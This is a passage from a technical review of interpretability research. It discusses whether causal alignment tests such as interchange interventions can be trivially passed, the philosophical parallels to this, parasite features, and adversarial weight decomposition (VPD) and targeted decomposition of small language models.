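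The full proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare neurons to record earlier variables. A small change to a state usually leaves its answer the same, so uncountably many states give each answer. Since there are only countably many swaps, the map never runs out of states.

These assumptions exclude some networks. In the equality network, setting the first pair of inputs to (0, 0) or (1, 1) produces the same hidden state, so no map could recover the value of $x_1$ from it. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights are almost surely input-injective, if one ignores rounding. They also tried 1.28 million inputs in a trained network and found no two with the same hidden state.

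### Experiments with random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps with invertible neural networks. They made the maps more powerful by adding and widening layers, and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new inputs.

They first trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 units on the equality task. With linear maps, IIA for the two relations fell sharply in the third layer, as expected from the original DAS experiments. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. In networks with random weights, the most powerful map still reached an IIA of over 80 percent.

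In the second task, Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters had to choose between two names, such as "Mary" and "John". The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues found maps with an IIA of 100 percent for randomly initialised models of all four sizes. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

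The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover these successes, but its proof suggests why they are possible. When nothing is swapped, the map returns the original state and the network gives its usual answer, right or wrong. But in a swap between two different inputs, the map can produce a state that leads to the right answer, even if the network could never have reached that state by itself.

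The size of the map needed for a high IIA still depended on training. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The size of the map needed therefore provides information about the network that the best achievable score does not.

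In another experiment the researchers knew which algorithm the network used, because they had trained it to use that one. Let $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ be the relations within three pairs of objects. The two candidate algorithms compute

$$(E_1 \wedge E_2) \vee (E_2 \wedge E_3) \qquad\text{and}\qquad E_2 \wedge (E_1 \vee E_3),$$

which always give the same answer. When they trained a network to use the first, linear maps at its second layer scored almost perfectly for the first and about 75 percent for the second. When they trained a network to use the second, the scores were almost perfect for the second and about 65 percent for the first. With nonlinear maps, these differences almost vanished. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results for random networks, because here the test failed to identify an algorithm that was known to be there.

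Even powerful maps failed on one algorithm for the equality task, which stores the whole first object. Its IIA stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps could memorise them, reaching 99 percent on those swaps, but with 1.28 million swaps it didn't exceed 55 percent even on its training data. The network probably keeps the identity of the first object in a form that is hard to recover. In its third layer, inputs with the same two relations could produce states only 0.0003 apart, while inputs with different relations produced states at least 0.015 apart.

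### Rocks, walls and computers

Philosophers had faced a similar problem with an early theory of computation. Under this theory, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that each step of one matches a step of the other. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes computation trivial, because almost any physical system would then carry out almost any computation.

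For example, suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through the physical states $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$, and a program alternates between two states, A and B. If A means "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and B means "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B and so runs the program, but only because someone chose the mapping to produce that sequence, as in the theorem.

David Chalmers replied that a computation has more structure than a sequence of states. In his account, the state of a computation has several parts, each corresponding to a part of the physical system, and the physical parts must affect one another as the computation requires. The mapping for the rock fails this test because it covers a single sequence of events and does not specify any parts or what would happen if one changed.

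Interchange interventions are a test of this kind because they change one part and check the effect. But the theorem shows that the test is still too easy to pass if a translation determines the parts. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the result as an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones. Its scope is narrower than that of Putnam's argument, which applied to ordinary objects. The theorem applies only to a network that already solves the task, and it covers only algorithms for that task.

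Requiring every part to be a separate group of neurons would block the proof, but it would also rule out the trained equality networks in which DAS found both relations only after a rotation. Some freedom in choosing the parts seems necessary, and how much is an open question.

### The reply from generalization

Geiger and colleagues responded to the theorem in August 2025. They are inclined to accept that even an unrestricted map is enough for a network to implement an algorithm, but they deny that every implemented algorithm explains what the network does. A suitable map gives an experimenter control, since it specifies how to alter the activations to get each result the algorithm predicts. They find it hard to see what more one could demand if the aim were only to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs.

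But researchers usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who learns the equality task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. Suppose the child checks whether the items in each pair match, then compares the two results. If the child can already tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, because only the comparison within the second pair involves new items and the final step stays the same.

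The odd circuit supports no such prediction. It passes every swap for the algorithm that compares the second pair separately, but it has no such comparison that could take in arrows. It would therefore be misleading to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the faces match. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would do on new versions of a task. For example, a new version of a price-comparison task might give prices in Turkish lira.

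Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their main test on the name task used new sentences, but these could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, nonlinear maps still had a perfect IIA and linear maps did reasonably well. The random model's map had apparently depended on particular names, while the trained model's map used something more general.

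Whether a test exposes the problem therefore depends on the kind of new input. New sentences with familiar names did not expose it. New inputs in the equality task, where the objects are random vectors, did not expose it either, and random networks still scored over 80 percent. It's hard to choose a good test without some idea of what the map might have memorised.

It also matters whether the map or the algorithm generalises. A map generalises if swaps succeed on new inputs, but this can happen even if the algorithm is useless for predicting what the network does without intervention. In the small Pythia models, for example, the algorithm predicts the correct name and a good map can make swaps produce it, but the models have not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues are mainly interested in predicting the system's own behaviour, which is a better test because the map cannot affect the result.

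Even that test can't always distinguish between algorithms. The two formulas for three pairs of objects agree on every input, so networks that computed them perfectly would behave identically. The formulas could still lead to different predictions about a network's mistakes or the effects of further training. For example, the first formula uses $E_2$ twice, so an implementation that computed $E_2$ separately each time could get one copy wrong and the other right. Without such evidence, the reply from generalization gives no reason to prefer either formula.

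Geiger and colleagues wrote that the contrived maps could not be learned even with multi-layered reversible networks. This is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but Sutter and colleagues learned highly accurate maps in the other cases. The difficulty of learning such maps therefore does not reliably protect against triviality.

### Assuming how features are encoded

The theorem leads to a first charge of circularity. Researchers use causal tests to find out how a network encodes its features, but the tests are informative only if researchers limit the alignment map, which requires an assumption about how the network encodes features. Sutter and colleagues therefore ask what such tests can reveal about encoding.

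A good reply is to base the limit on something other than the features one hopes to find. The network's design gives one reason to prefer linear maps, since a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights can directly read any variable whose value is a weighted sum of the activations. But this reason applies to only one step. Several layers together can read much more complicated combinations, as the later layers of any useful network do.

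Linear maps also allow some false features. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding to a language model a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but isn't connected to anything later in the model. Let g be this neuron's value, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n be a number that makes the next verb plural when positive. Suppose n = −1 for singular subjects of either gender.

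A linear change of coordinates turns the pair (g, n) into (g, n − g). A man then gives (−1, 0) and a woman gives (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from the woman to the man gives (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1. The verb becomes plural, although the gender neuron has no effect on anything. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, because it connects a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that linear maps can create such features whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

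This resembles the earlier illusion in which a patch activated a dormant unit. But here, ordinary sentences with plural subjects also make n positive, so the patch does not necessarily put the model in a strange state. Checking that patched states look natural might therefore miss the problem.

The researchers found the gender-to-number feature in Pythia-1b using a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. It also worked on sentences kept out of training. This case is easy to reject because the algorithm fails even without a swap. The unaltered model writes a singular verb after a singular subject of either gender.

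Their second case is more worrying because the algorithm gives the right answers. To add 27 and 64, you can add the last digits, carry a one and add the first digits. Copying "no carry" from another sum should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one that also passed the test on new sums. That map also let the researchers use carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no ordinary method of addition would require.

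When the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so removing the map's dimensions may have had a small effect. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model could have compensated. The evidence that the model does not normally use this subspace to carry the one is good but not conclusive, and the model may represent the carry in another way.

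In a further, more revealing check, the researchers moved activations throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded where the answer changed. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Because this check uses the positions of unaltered inputs, it provides evidence that successful swaps do not.

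Researchers can also run the same search on a random network, or count the map as part of the explanation. In the 16-input case, the explanation would then be a short algorithm plus a table of 240 answers, which is a poor explanation of a network that works without either. But Sutter and colleagues point out that earlier researchers who used probes never agreed on how much accuracy justifies a more complicated probe, and the same problem arises for maps.

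Together these replies make the circularity harmless, though they don't remove it. Assuming that a variable is encoded linearly is acceptable if the search can fail, because the results can then count against the assumption. Searches with linear maps do fail, for example in random networks tested on new names. A successful search still supports only the conditional claim that the network uses this variable if it encodes such variables in roughly the assumed way.

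### Defining features by other features

The second objection is that the definition is circular, because features and the later parts that read them are defined in terms of each other. For example, $E_1$ is defined as the relation that the final step compares with $E_2$, and the final step is defined as the one that compares $E_1$ with $E_2$.

Definitions can refer to each other without being circular if something outside them is already fixed. The equations x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 each contain both unknowns, but together they give x = 2 and y = 1 because the numbers on the right are known. In a causal model, the inputs and outputs serve as the known numbers because their meaning is agreed in advance. The Local Interaction Basis avoids circularity by working backwards from the output.

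Anchoring the definition in the output therefore removes this circularity, but the definition can still have many solutions, as the equation x + y = 3 does by itself. Under the theorem, every algorithm for the task still passes even though the meaning of every input and output is fixed. The exhaustive search of small Boolean networks found multiple algorithms even without such powerful maps. This lack of uniqueness is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

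The anchor also works better for a whole model than for part of one. A language model's output is a word, and nobody disputes which word it is. If researchers study only a few middle layers, the outputs are more activations, which they have to interpret before using them as an anchor. They can avoid this by running the rest of the model and measuring the effect on the final word, but many different changes in the middle layers may have the same effect on that word.

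The definition of a parasite feature also faces the charge of circularity. Sutter, Yao and colleagues define it as a feature that links two directions that operate independently in the model, but they have no complete definition of independence. They suggest two signs of it. The first is that the directions concern unrelated things, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, which assumes that researchers already know what each direction represents. The second is that moving along one direction does not shift the point on the other at which the answer changes. Researchers can measure this without knowing what either direction represents, so it could avoid the circularity. Sutter, Yao and colleagues present these signs as generally sufficient but not necessary, since directions that influence each other may still belong to separate processes.

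### Needing a measure of simplicity

Defining features by mechanisms in the weights seems to avoid both problems. This approach doesn't require choosing an alignment map, and the mechanisms must add up to the network's actual weights. In the odd circuit, the weights from $(d_1, d_2)$ to the output are (0, 1), so the output step depends only on $d_2$, and nobody can add a comparison of $E_1$ and $E_2$ to it.

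Fixing the total does not fix how one divides it, however. The same weights are also the sum of two parts,

$$(0, 1) = (5, 1) + (-5, 0),$$

each of which reads $d_1$. Their readings cancel, so the output is correct as long as both parts stay in place. To reject this split, one needs a rule such as preferring as few active parts as possible. When $d_1 = d_2 = 1$, the odd split needs both parts, whereas the original weights need only one. Methods that minimise causal importance apply a rule of this kind.

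The third objection is that such rules are circular. If a mechanism is whatever makes the description of a network simplest, and a description counts as simple when it uses few mechanisms, then each definition depends on the other.

Researchers can define simplicity without mentioning mechanisms or features. For example, the rank of a matrix depends only on its entries, and whether removing a part changes the output depends only on the weights and the inputs. Defining a mechanism in terms of such a measure is not circular.

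The choice of measure still affects the result, as did the choice of rule for merging parts that are often active together. This is harmless if the same parts appear under several reasonable measures, or if the researcher claims only that they are the simplest parts under a particular measure, but it is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have found the network's only true mechanisms.

Geiger and colleagues offer an empirical reason for preferring simple explanations. They cite evidence that both people and neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions, and that networks sometimes replace memorised answers with a general method as they begin to generalise. If so, training is more likely to have produced a simple algorithm than a complex one. Researchers can test this claim about learning without first deciding what the features are. It gives no support to algorithms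 found in random, untrained networks, and it may also mislead researchers studying trained networks that have memorised part of their task.

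## Decomposing the weights of language models, 2026

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits a network's weights into parts, so that removing any combination of the parts an input doesn't need should leave the output unchanged. It tests this only on random combinations, which can easily miss the ones that change the output when a language model has thousands of parts. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for the removals that change the output most. They used it to split the attention and MLP weights of a small language model.

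### Searching for the worst combination

VPD uses the same rank-one subcomponents and mask ranges as SPD, with each mask between its subcomponent's causal importance and 1. A low average error over random masks can hide a serious flaw. Suppose the output fails only when 20 particular unimportant subcomponents all have masks below one half. Random masks would do this about once in a million draws, so training would hardly ever correct the flaw. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training on random masks alone, an adversary could choose masks that made the output worse than random.

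VPD keeps the random masks and adds a second loss for the worst masks it can find:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_{r}\; D\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W'(r))\big).$$

Here r sets each mask within its permitted range, W′(r) denotes the masked weights, and D measures the difference between the two outputs. The adversary approximates the maximum by computing how the error changes with each mask and moving the masks in the direction that increases the error. During training, it keeps one set of masks from batch to batch and updates it three times per batch, because starting over with each batch would be slow.

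The subcomponents need not add up exactly to the original weights. VPD treats the difference as one more subcomponent, fixes its importance at 0 and lets the adversary remove it too. This discourages solutions that leave useful computation in the difference.

Another new loss is meant to keep a single subcomponent from combining two circuits. Two circuits used on different inputs can add up to a rank-one matrix, and the researchers saw signs of such mixtures in some decompositions. VPD adds a penalty proportional to $s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$, where $s_c$ is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch. This expression equals $4\log_2 5 \approx 9.3$ for one subcomponent that is fully important on four inputs, compared with a total of $4\log_2 3 \approx 6.3$ for two subcomponents that are each fully important on two.

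The new penalty can split weights too finely. In the equality network, dividing the part of $W_2$ that reads p into one part for $h_1$ and one for $h_2$ did not change SPD's losses. The new penalty favours this division, although the network never uses the distinction.

### A lookup table that fits every input

Bushnaq and colleagues use an example to explain why every combination matters. They extend the cheat with expert networks to a lookup table, a decomposition with a separate part for every input in the dataset. This decomposition reproduces each output perfectly but gives no information about the network.

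For example, suppose a network adds two numbers, so its weights are (1, 1), and the dataset contains only A = (1, 2) and B = (2, 1). The network outputs 3 for both. One could invent a part $\theta_A = (3, 0)$ for A, a part $\theta_B = (0, 3)$ for B, and a remainder of (−2, −2) so that the three add up to (1, 1).

| Parts left on | Weights | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
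| $\theta_A$ | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| $\theta_B$ | (0, 3) | 6 | 3 |
| $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ | (3, 3) | 9 | 9 |
| $\theta_A$ and the remainder | (1, −2) | −3 | 0 |

This decomposition passes if the only test is to delete every part except the one assigned to the input. Its parts add up to the weights, and each input needs just one of them. But it falsely implies that, on A, the network triples the first number and ignores the second. It also fails on new inputs, such as (1, 1), where the network gives 2 but $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ each give 3. The same trick works for any network and doesn't require looking inside it.

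Requiring parts to be removable in any combination rules this out. The table lists $\theta_B$ as unimportant on input A, so leaving it on should not change the output, but the output rises to 9. The invented parts could meet the requirement only if all three counted as important on both inputs. A single part with weights (1, 1) meets it with one important part instead of three, and describes what the network does.

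The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. Let $S_1$ be the set of parts that matter on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set that matter on $x_2$. A network containing both sets should still work on each input:

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2}\theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1}\theta_i\Big),$$

and likewise for $x_2$. This follows because the parts added to $S_1$ are unimportant on $x_1$, so they may be on or off. In the lookup table, combining the explanations of A and B gives 9 on both inputs. With a sound decomposition, researchers could study one sentence at a time and gradually build up an account of a wider skill, such as closing brackets.

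### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They split 24 of its weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to activations and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed for, 9,972 remained in use, and the model needed about 205 of them at each position in a text.

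The table shows how well the decomposed model predicted text without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to predict text as well as the decomposed model did.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Important ones, others randomly masked | 2.84 | 26.9 |
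| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

Together, the subcomponents nearly reproduce the model. But the 205 or so that count as important on a given token, used alone, predict only as well as the original model did after about an eighth of its training. Leaving the supposedly unimportant subcomponents partly on improves the predictions, so some of them contribute.

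Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which replace a model's MLPs with wider layers in which only a few units are active at a time. With similar numbers of active parts, VPD increased the prediction loss less. But VPD was trained to reproduce the model's output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce activations layer by layer. When they trained the transcoders to reproduce the output too, VPD no longer did better. The best transcoders with 16 active units per layer increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

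However, those transcoders had learned from the original model's activations. When each one instead received activations altered by the transcoders before it, the increase rose to about 3. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement tested. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another in a particular setting, so VPD's advantage is stability across arrangements rather than accuracy.

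VPD also resisted feature splitting in this model. With between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 by the measure used for that comparison, while the number of transcoder units in use grew roughly in line with the number available. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that VPD avoids feature splitting in principle as well as in practice. The practical result is encouraging, but the division of p in the equality network shows that the claim that VPD avoids splitting in principle is too strong.

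### Computations spread over attention heads

Researchers often treat attention heads as units, but a subcomponent of an attention matrix can span all the heads in its layer. The score that determines how much position t attends to position t′ is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

$$\text{score}(t,t') = \sum_{c,c'} (V_c\cdot a_t)\,\big(U_c^{\top} R\, U_{c'}\big)\,(V_{c'}\cdot a_{t'}),$$

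where c is a query subcomponent, c′ is a key subcomponent and R accounts for the distance between the positions. Each head has its own $U_c$ and $U_{c'}$, so one pair can contribute to several heads.

In the model's second layer, one pair is important on nearly every token and raises attention to recent positions in several heads. When the researchers removed its query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had concentrated on them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. This is good evidence for a single mechanism that the usual analysis would divide among several "previous-token heads".

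The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens, which makes later positions attend to earlier boundaries in the text. One head can therefore contribute to several behaviours. In a discussion of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to separate many circuits in one layer with VPD if the model used all of them at every position.

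### Two meanings of "active"

A subcomponent can respond strongly to an input without affecting the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish its causal importance from its activation, which is

$$\lVert U_c\rVert\,(V_c\cdot a).$$

The activation measures how strongly the subcomponent responds at its own layer, whatever happens afterwards.

For example, one query subcomponent has a high activation on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem". After "she" or "they", its activation is still high but its importance is usually zero. This is because a query subcomponent affects the attention score only through its product with a key subcomponent, and the two key subcomponents that this one mainly interacts with respond to words such as "it" and "there".

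If a feature is defined as the property of the input that activates a mechanism, the feature here is a linking verb. Using importance instead of activation narrows it to a linking verb that follows "it" or "there".

The equality network has the same ambiguity. The part that reads p has an activation of $\sqrt3$ whenever the first pair is unequal. Its importance is 1 if the second pair is equal, but only about 0.005 if that pair is unequal too. Activation therefore tracks whether the first pair is unequal, the variable that passed every swap, while importance also depends on the second pair. Activation seems the better guide to what a part reads, and importance to when the network's output depends on it. But activation can't define features on its own, because many parts in a crowded layer respond slightly to unrelated inputs.

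### Six parts or 150

The adversary also changes how large a circuit appears to be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, at first by simply deleting the rest. Six were enough, and keeping only those raised the probability to 0.895. Four of them carry gender information from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns.

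Six subcomponents can produce the word "her" by themselves, but its probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, because the six can't suppress the pathways that would predict something else. When the search included the adversary, it kept 150 subcomponents, and "her" still had a probability of 0.443 under adversarial masks.

A second example uses ordinary ablation, which avoids the possible objection that an adversary creates artificial conditions. The full model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention outputs in the second layer reduced the probability to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from the isolated circuit, with the rest of the model deleted, left it close to 1. Testing only the isolated circuit would therefore have suggested that those outputs were unnecessary.

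Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, which don't use an adversary. The criticism seems fair when researchers claim to have found everything involved in a prediction, but a claim that six parts are sufficient when they run alone is still true.

### Editing single subcomponents

If a subcomponent is a real mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is important at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

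They compared this edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby text than the manual edit but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects than the edit on both. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model had unusually specialised subcomponents. The edit confirms what this subcomponent does, but it doesn't show that VPD is a better way to edit models.

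*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an August 2026 follow-up from the AI company Goodfire, reports a more favourable case. Goodfire trained a single number, a multiplier for a subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Training on about four tokens of German text reduced the model's predictions of German to chance and hardly affected English. LoRA needed 32 tokens. The edit also had little effect on French and Spanish, though the training included nothing to preserve them.

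As noted in the write-up, the comparison understates the data used because the decomposition had already seen German text. The edit also harmed Italian, so the label was incomplete. Labels were still useful, since an earlier version that adjusted 16 subcomponents usually damaged the other languages until the experimenter noticed that most of the labels referred to foreign text in general. The most effective multiplier was negative, which reverses the subcomponent, so this edit went beyond what VPD tests in training.

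### How much robustness to require

The decomposition fails its own standard of robustness to every permitted combination. The table shows how far the output moved from the original as the adversary took more steps to find harmful masks.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among its 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, removing only supposedly unimportant weights therefore makes the model much worse than a uniform guess. Explanations of single inputs may still combine in practice, but the decomposition doesn't guarantee that they will.

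Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. A network can store more circuits than it has neurons if it uses only a few at a time. The idle circuits add a little noise to the result, but it mostly cancels. If 10,000 idle circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 at random, their total is typically about 0.1 in size. An adversary that removed only the negative contributions would raise the total to about 5. To resist this, a decomposition would have to treat nearly every idle circuit as important, and its description of the network would no longer be short.

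As a compromise, they evaluate with an adversary that must use the same masks on every text in a batch. The noise differs in sign from one input to another, so shared masks can't exploit all of it, but a systematic flaw will still show up on many inputs at once. They also suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model.

This standard is reasonable, but systematic flaws probably account for some of the failure in the table. Those tests already used shared masks on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, which leaves much less room to exploit random noise. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect that much greater robustness is achievable.

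### Larger models and narrower targets

In an independent comparison, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026, *Weights Read and Write Features*) found that VPD worked poorly on larger models. They applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models. They then showed a language model four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one text from another subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

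| Model | VPD, odd text found (%) | Their own method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37 | 68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22 | 57 |

When Cao and colleagues removed VPD subcomponents to change a chosen feature of the matrix's output, the effect was no more specific than when they removed random ones. But on Bushnaq and colleagues' own model, VPD subcomponents had been about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoders' once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same cutoff on the two larger models, and it didn't help.

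The test is limited because VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, and Cao and colleagues were comparing it with a method of their own. Their method links each weight part to a feature in a dictionary of activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's immediate output. This makes the parts easier to interpret, but training no longer depends on whether later layers use the parts' output. The method therefore drops part of the causal requirement that motivated weight decomposition.

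In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey instead decomposed only the weights needed for chosen inputs. Their method trains on both this target text and ordinary text. On the target text, a sparse set of subcomponents must reproduce the output even when an adversary removes everything else. On ordinary text, a catch-all part containing all the remaining weights stays active. Training penalizes subcomponents for being important on either kind of text, so anything the target doesn't need moves into the catch-all part. The ordinary text also keeps the subcomponents from interfering with unrelated behaviour.

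The researchers ran a partial decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model to find the weights for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. It took about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on every other kind of text tested. Some parts were very specific, such as one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

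A stricter test used a 12-layer model that completes the Python code "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of subcomponents and swapped the directions they write, rescaling them to match their usual activations, without changing the directions they read. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", even within ordinary code, while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the subcomponents carry the two associations, because the decomposition had not been trained for this test and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried no other pairs.

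On the same prompts, two runs on the smaller model from different random starts gave very similar subcomponents, especially in the directions they read. Separate decompositions of each prompt also agreed with a joint one. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a close match in the separate ones.

Full decompositions agree less across runs. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its nearest counterpart in another run and found average cosine similarities of 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for those read. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13, and ordinary transcoders up to 0.81. The researchers suspect that many decompositions may be equally faithful, rather than one being the true set of mechanisms.

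How finely the method divides the network also depends on the choice of target text. The two Python prompts use 77 subcomponents in the targeted decomposition but 1,708 in the full one. This is partly because two subcomponents that are always active together on the target text, in constant proportion, can merge into one.

### When two parts do the same job

Requiring parts to be removable in any combination doesn't protect duplicates. Take min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, where either part is enough. With masks $m_a$ and $m_b$, the output is $\min(1, m_a + m_b)$. It stays at 1 for all permitted masks if the two importances satisfy

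$$g_a + g_b \ge 1.$$

Training then selects among the possibilities by minimising the importance loss, $g_a^{\,p} + g_b^{\,p}$. VPD starts training with p = 2, where the loss is 0.5 if each part has an importance of ½ and 1 if one part has all the importance. By the end, p is 0.4 and these losses are about 1.52 and 1, so the final description keeps one duplicate and drops the other. This passes the adversarial test because removing the dropped part leaves the output unchanged.

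The opposite happens when two parts cancel. If the output is a − b and a equals b, removing both parts leaves it at 0, but removing either one alone changes it.

| With a = b = 1 | min(1, a + b) | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the intact network | 1 | 0 |
| After removing a | 1 | −1 |
| After removing b | 1 | 1 |
| After removing both | 0 | 0 |
| Importances that cost least in the end | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

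It is right to include both of two parts that cancel, because the output depends on each. Leaving out one of two duplicate parts is harder to defend. The description still gives the right output on the given input, but it wrongly implies that removing the copy it kept would change that output. Someone trying to erase a fact might remove the only copy the decomposition reported and find that the model can still produce the fact.

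How much gets lost depends on the data. If b sometimes works without a, it will be important on those inputs, and the decomposition can find it there. If the two always occur together, b may never be important. It can then remain among the weights with no known use in a full decomposition, or end up in the catch-all part of a targeted one.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for missing duplicates by removing each subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a circuit containing only the active subcomponents. If the full model has a hidden copy of a subcomponent, removing that subcomponent should do little damage to the full model but more to the circuit, as in Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

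To check that the test could detect duplicates, the researchers trained a small transformer to copy a number. During training they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so the model had to learn to copy in each layer separately. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the test flagged hidden copies for many of the ones the decomposition kept.

In the language models, the test showed no sign of missing duplicates for numpy and pandas, but it flagged some subcomponents in the CSS decomposition. This evidence is preliminary because the test works only when a hidden copy compensates almost completely. It therefore covered only a small fraction of the subcomponents, and it would miss partial backups like those in GPT-2. A possible remedy is to remove the mechanisms already found and decompose what is left, much as Gong and colleagues search for backup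 heads after removing the primary ones.
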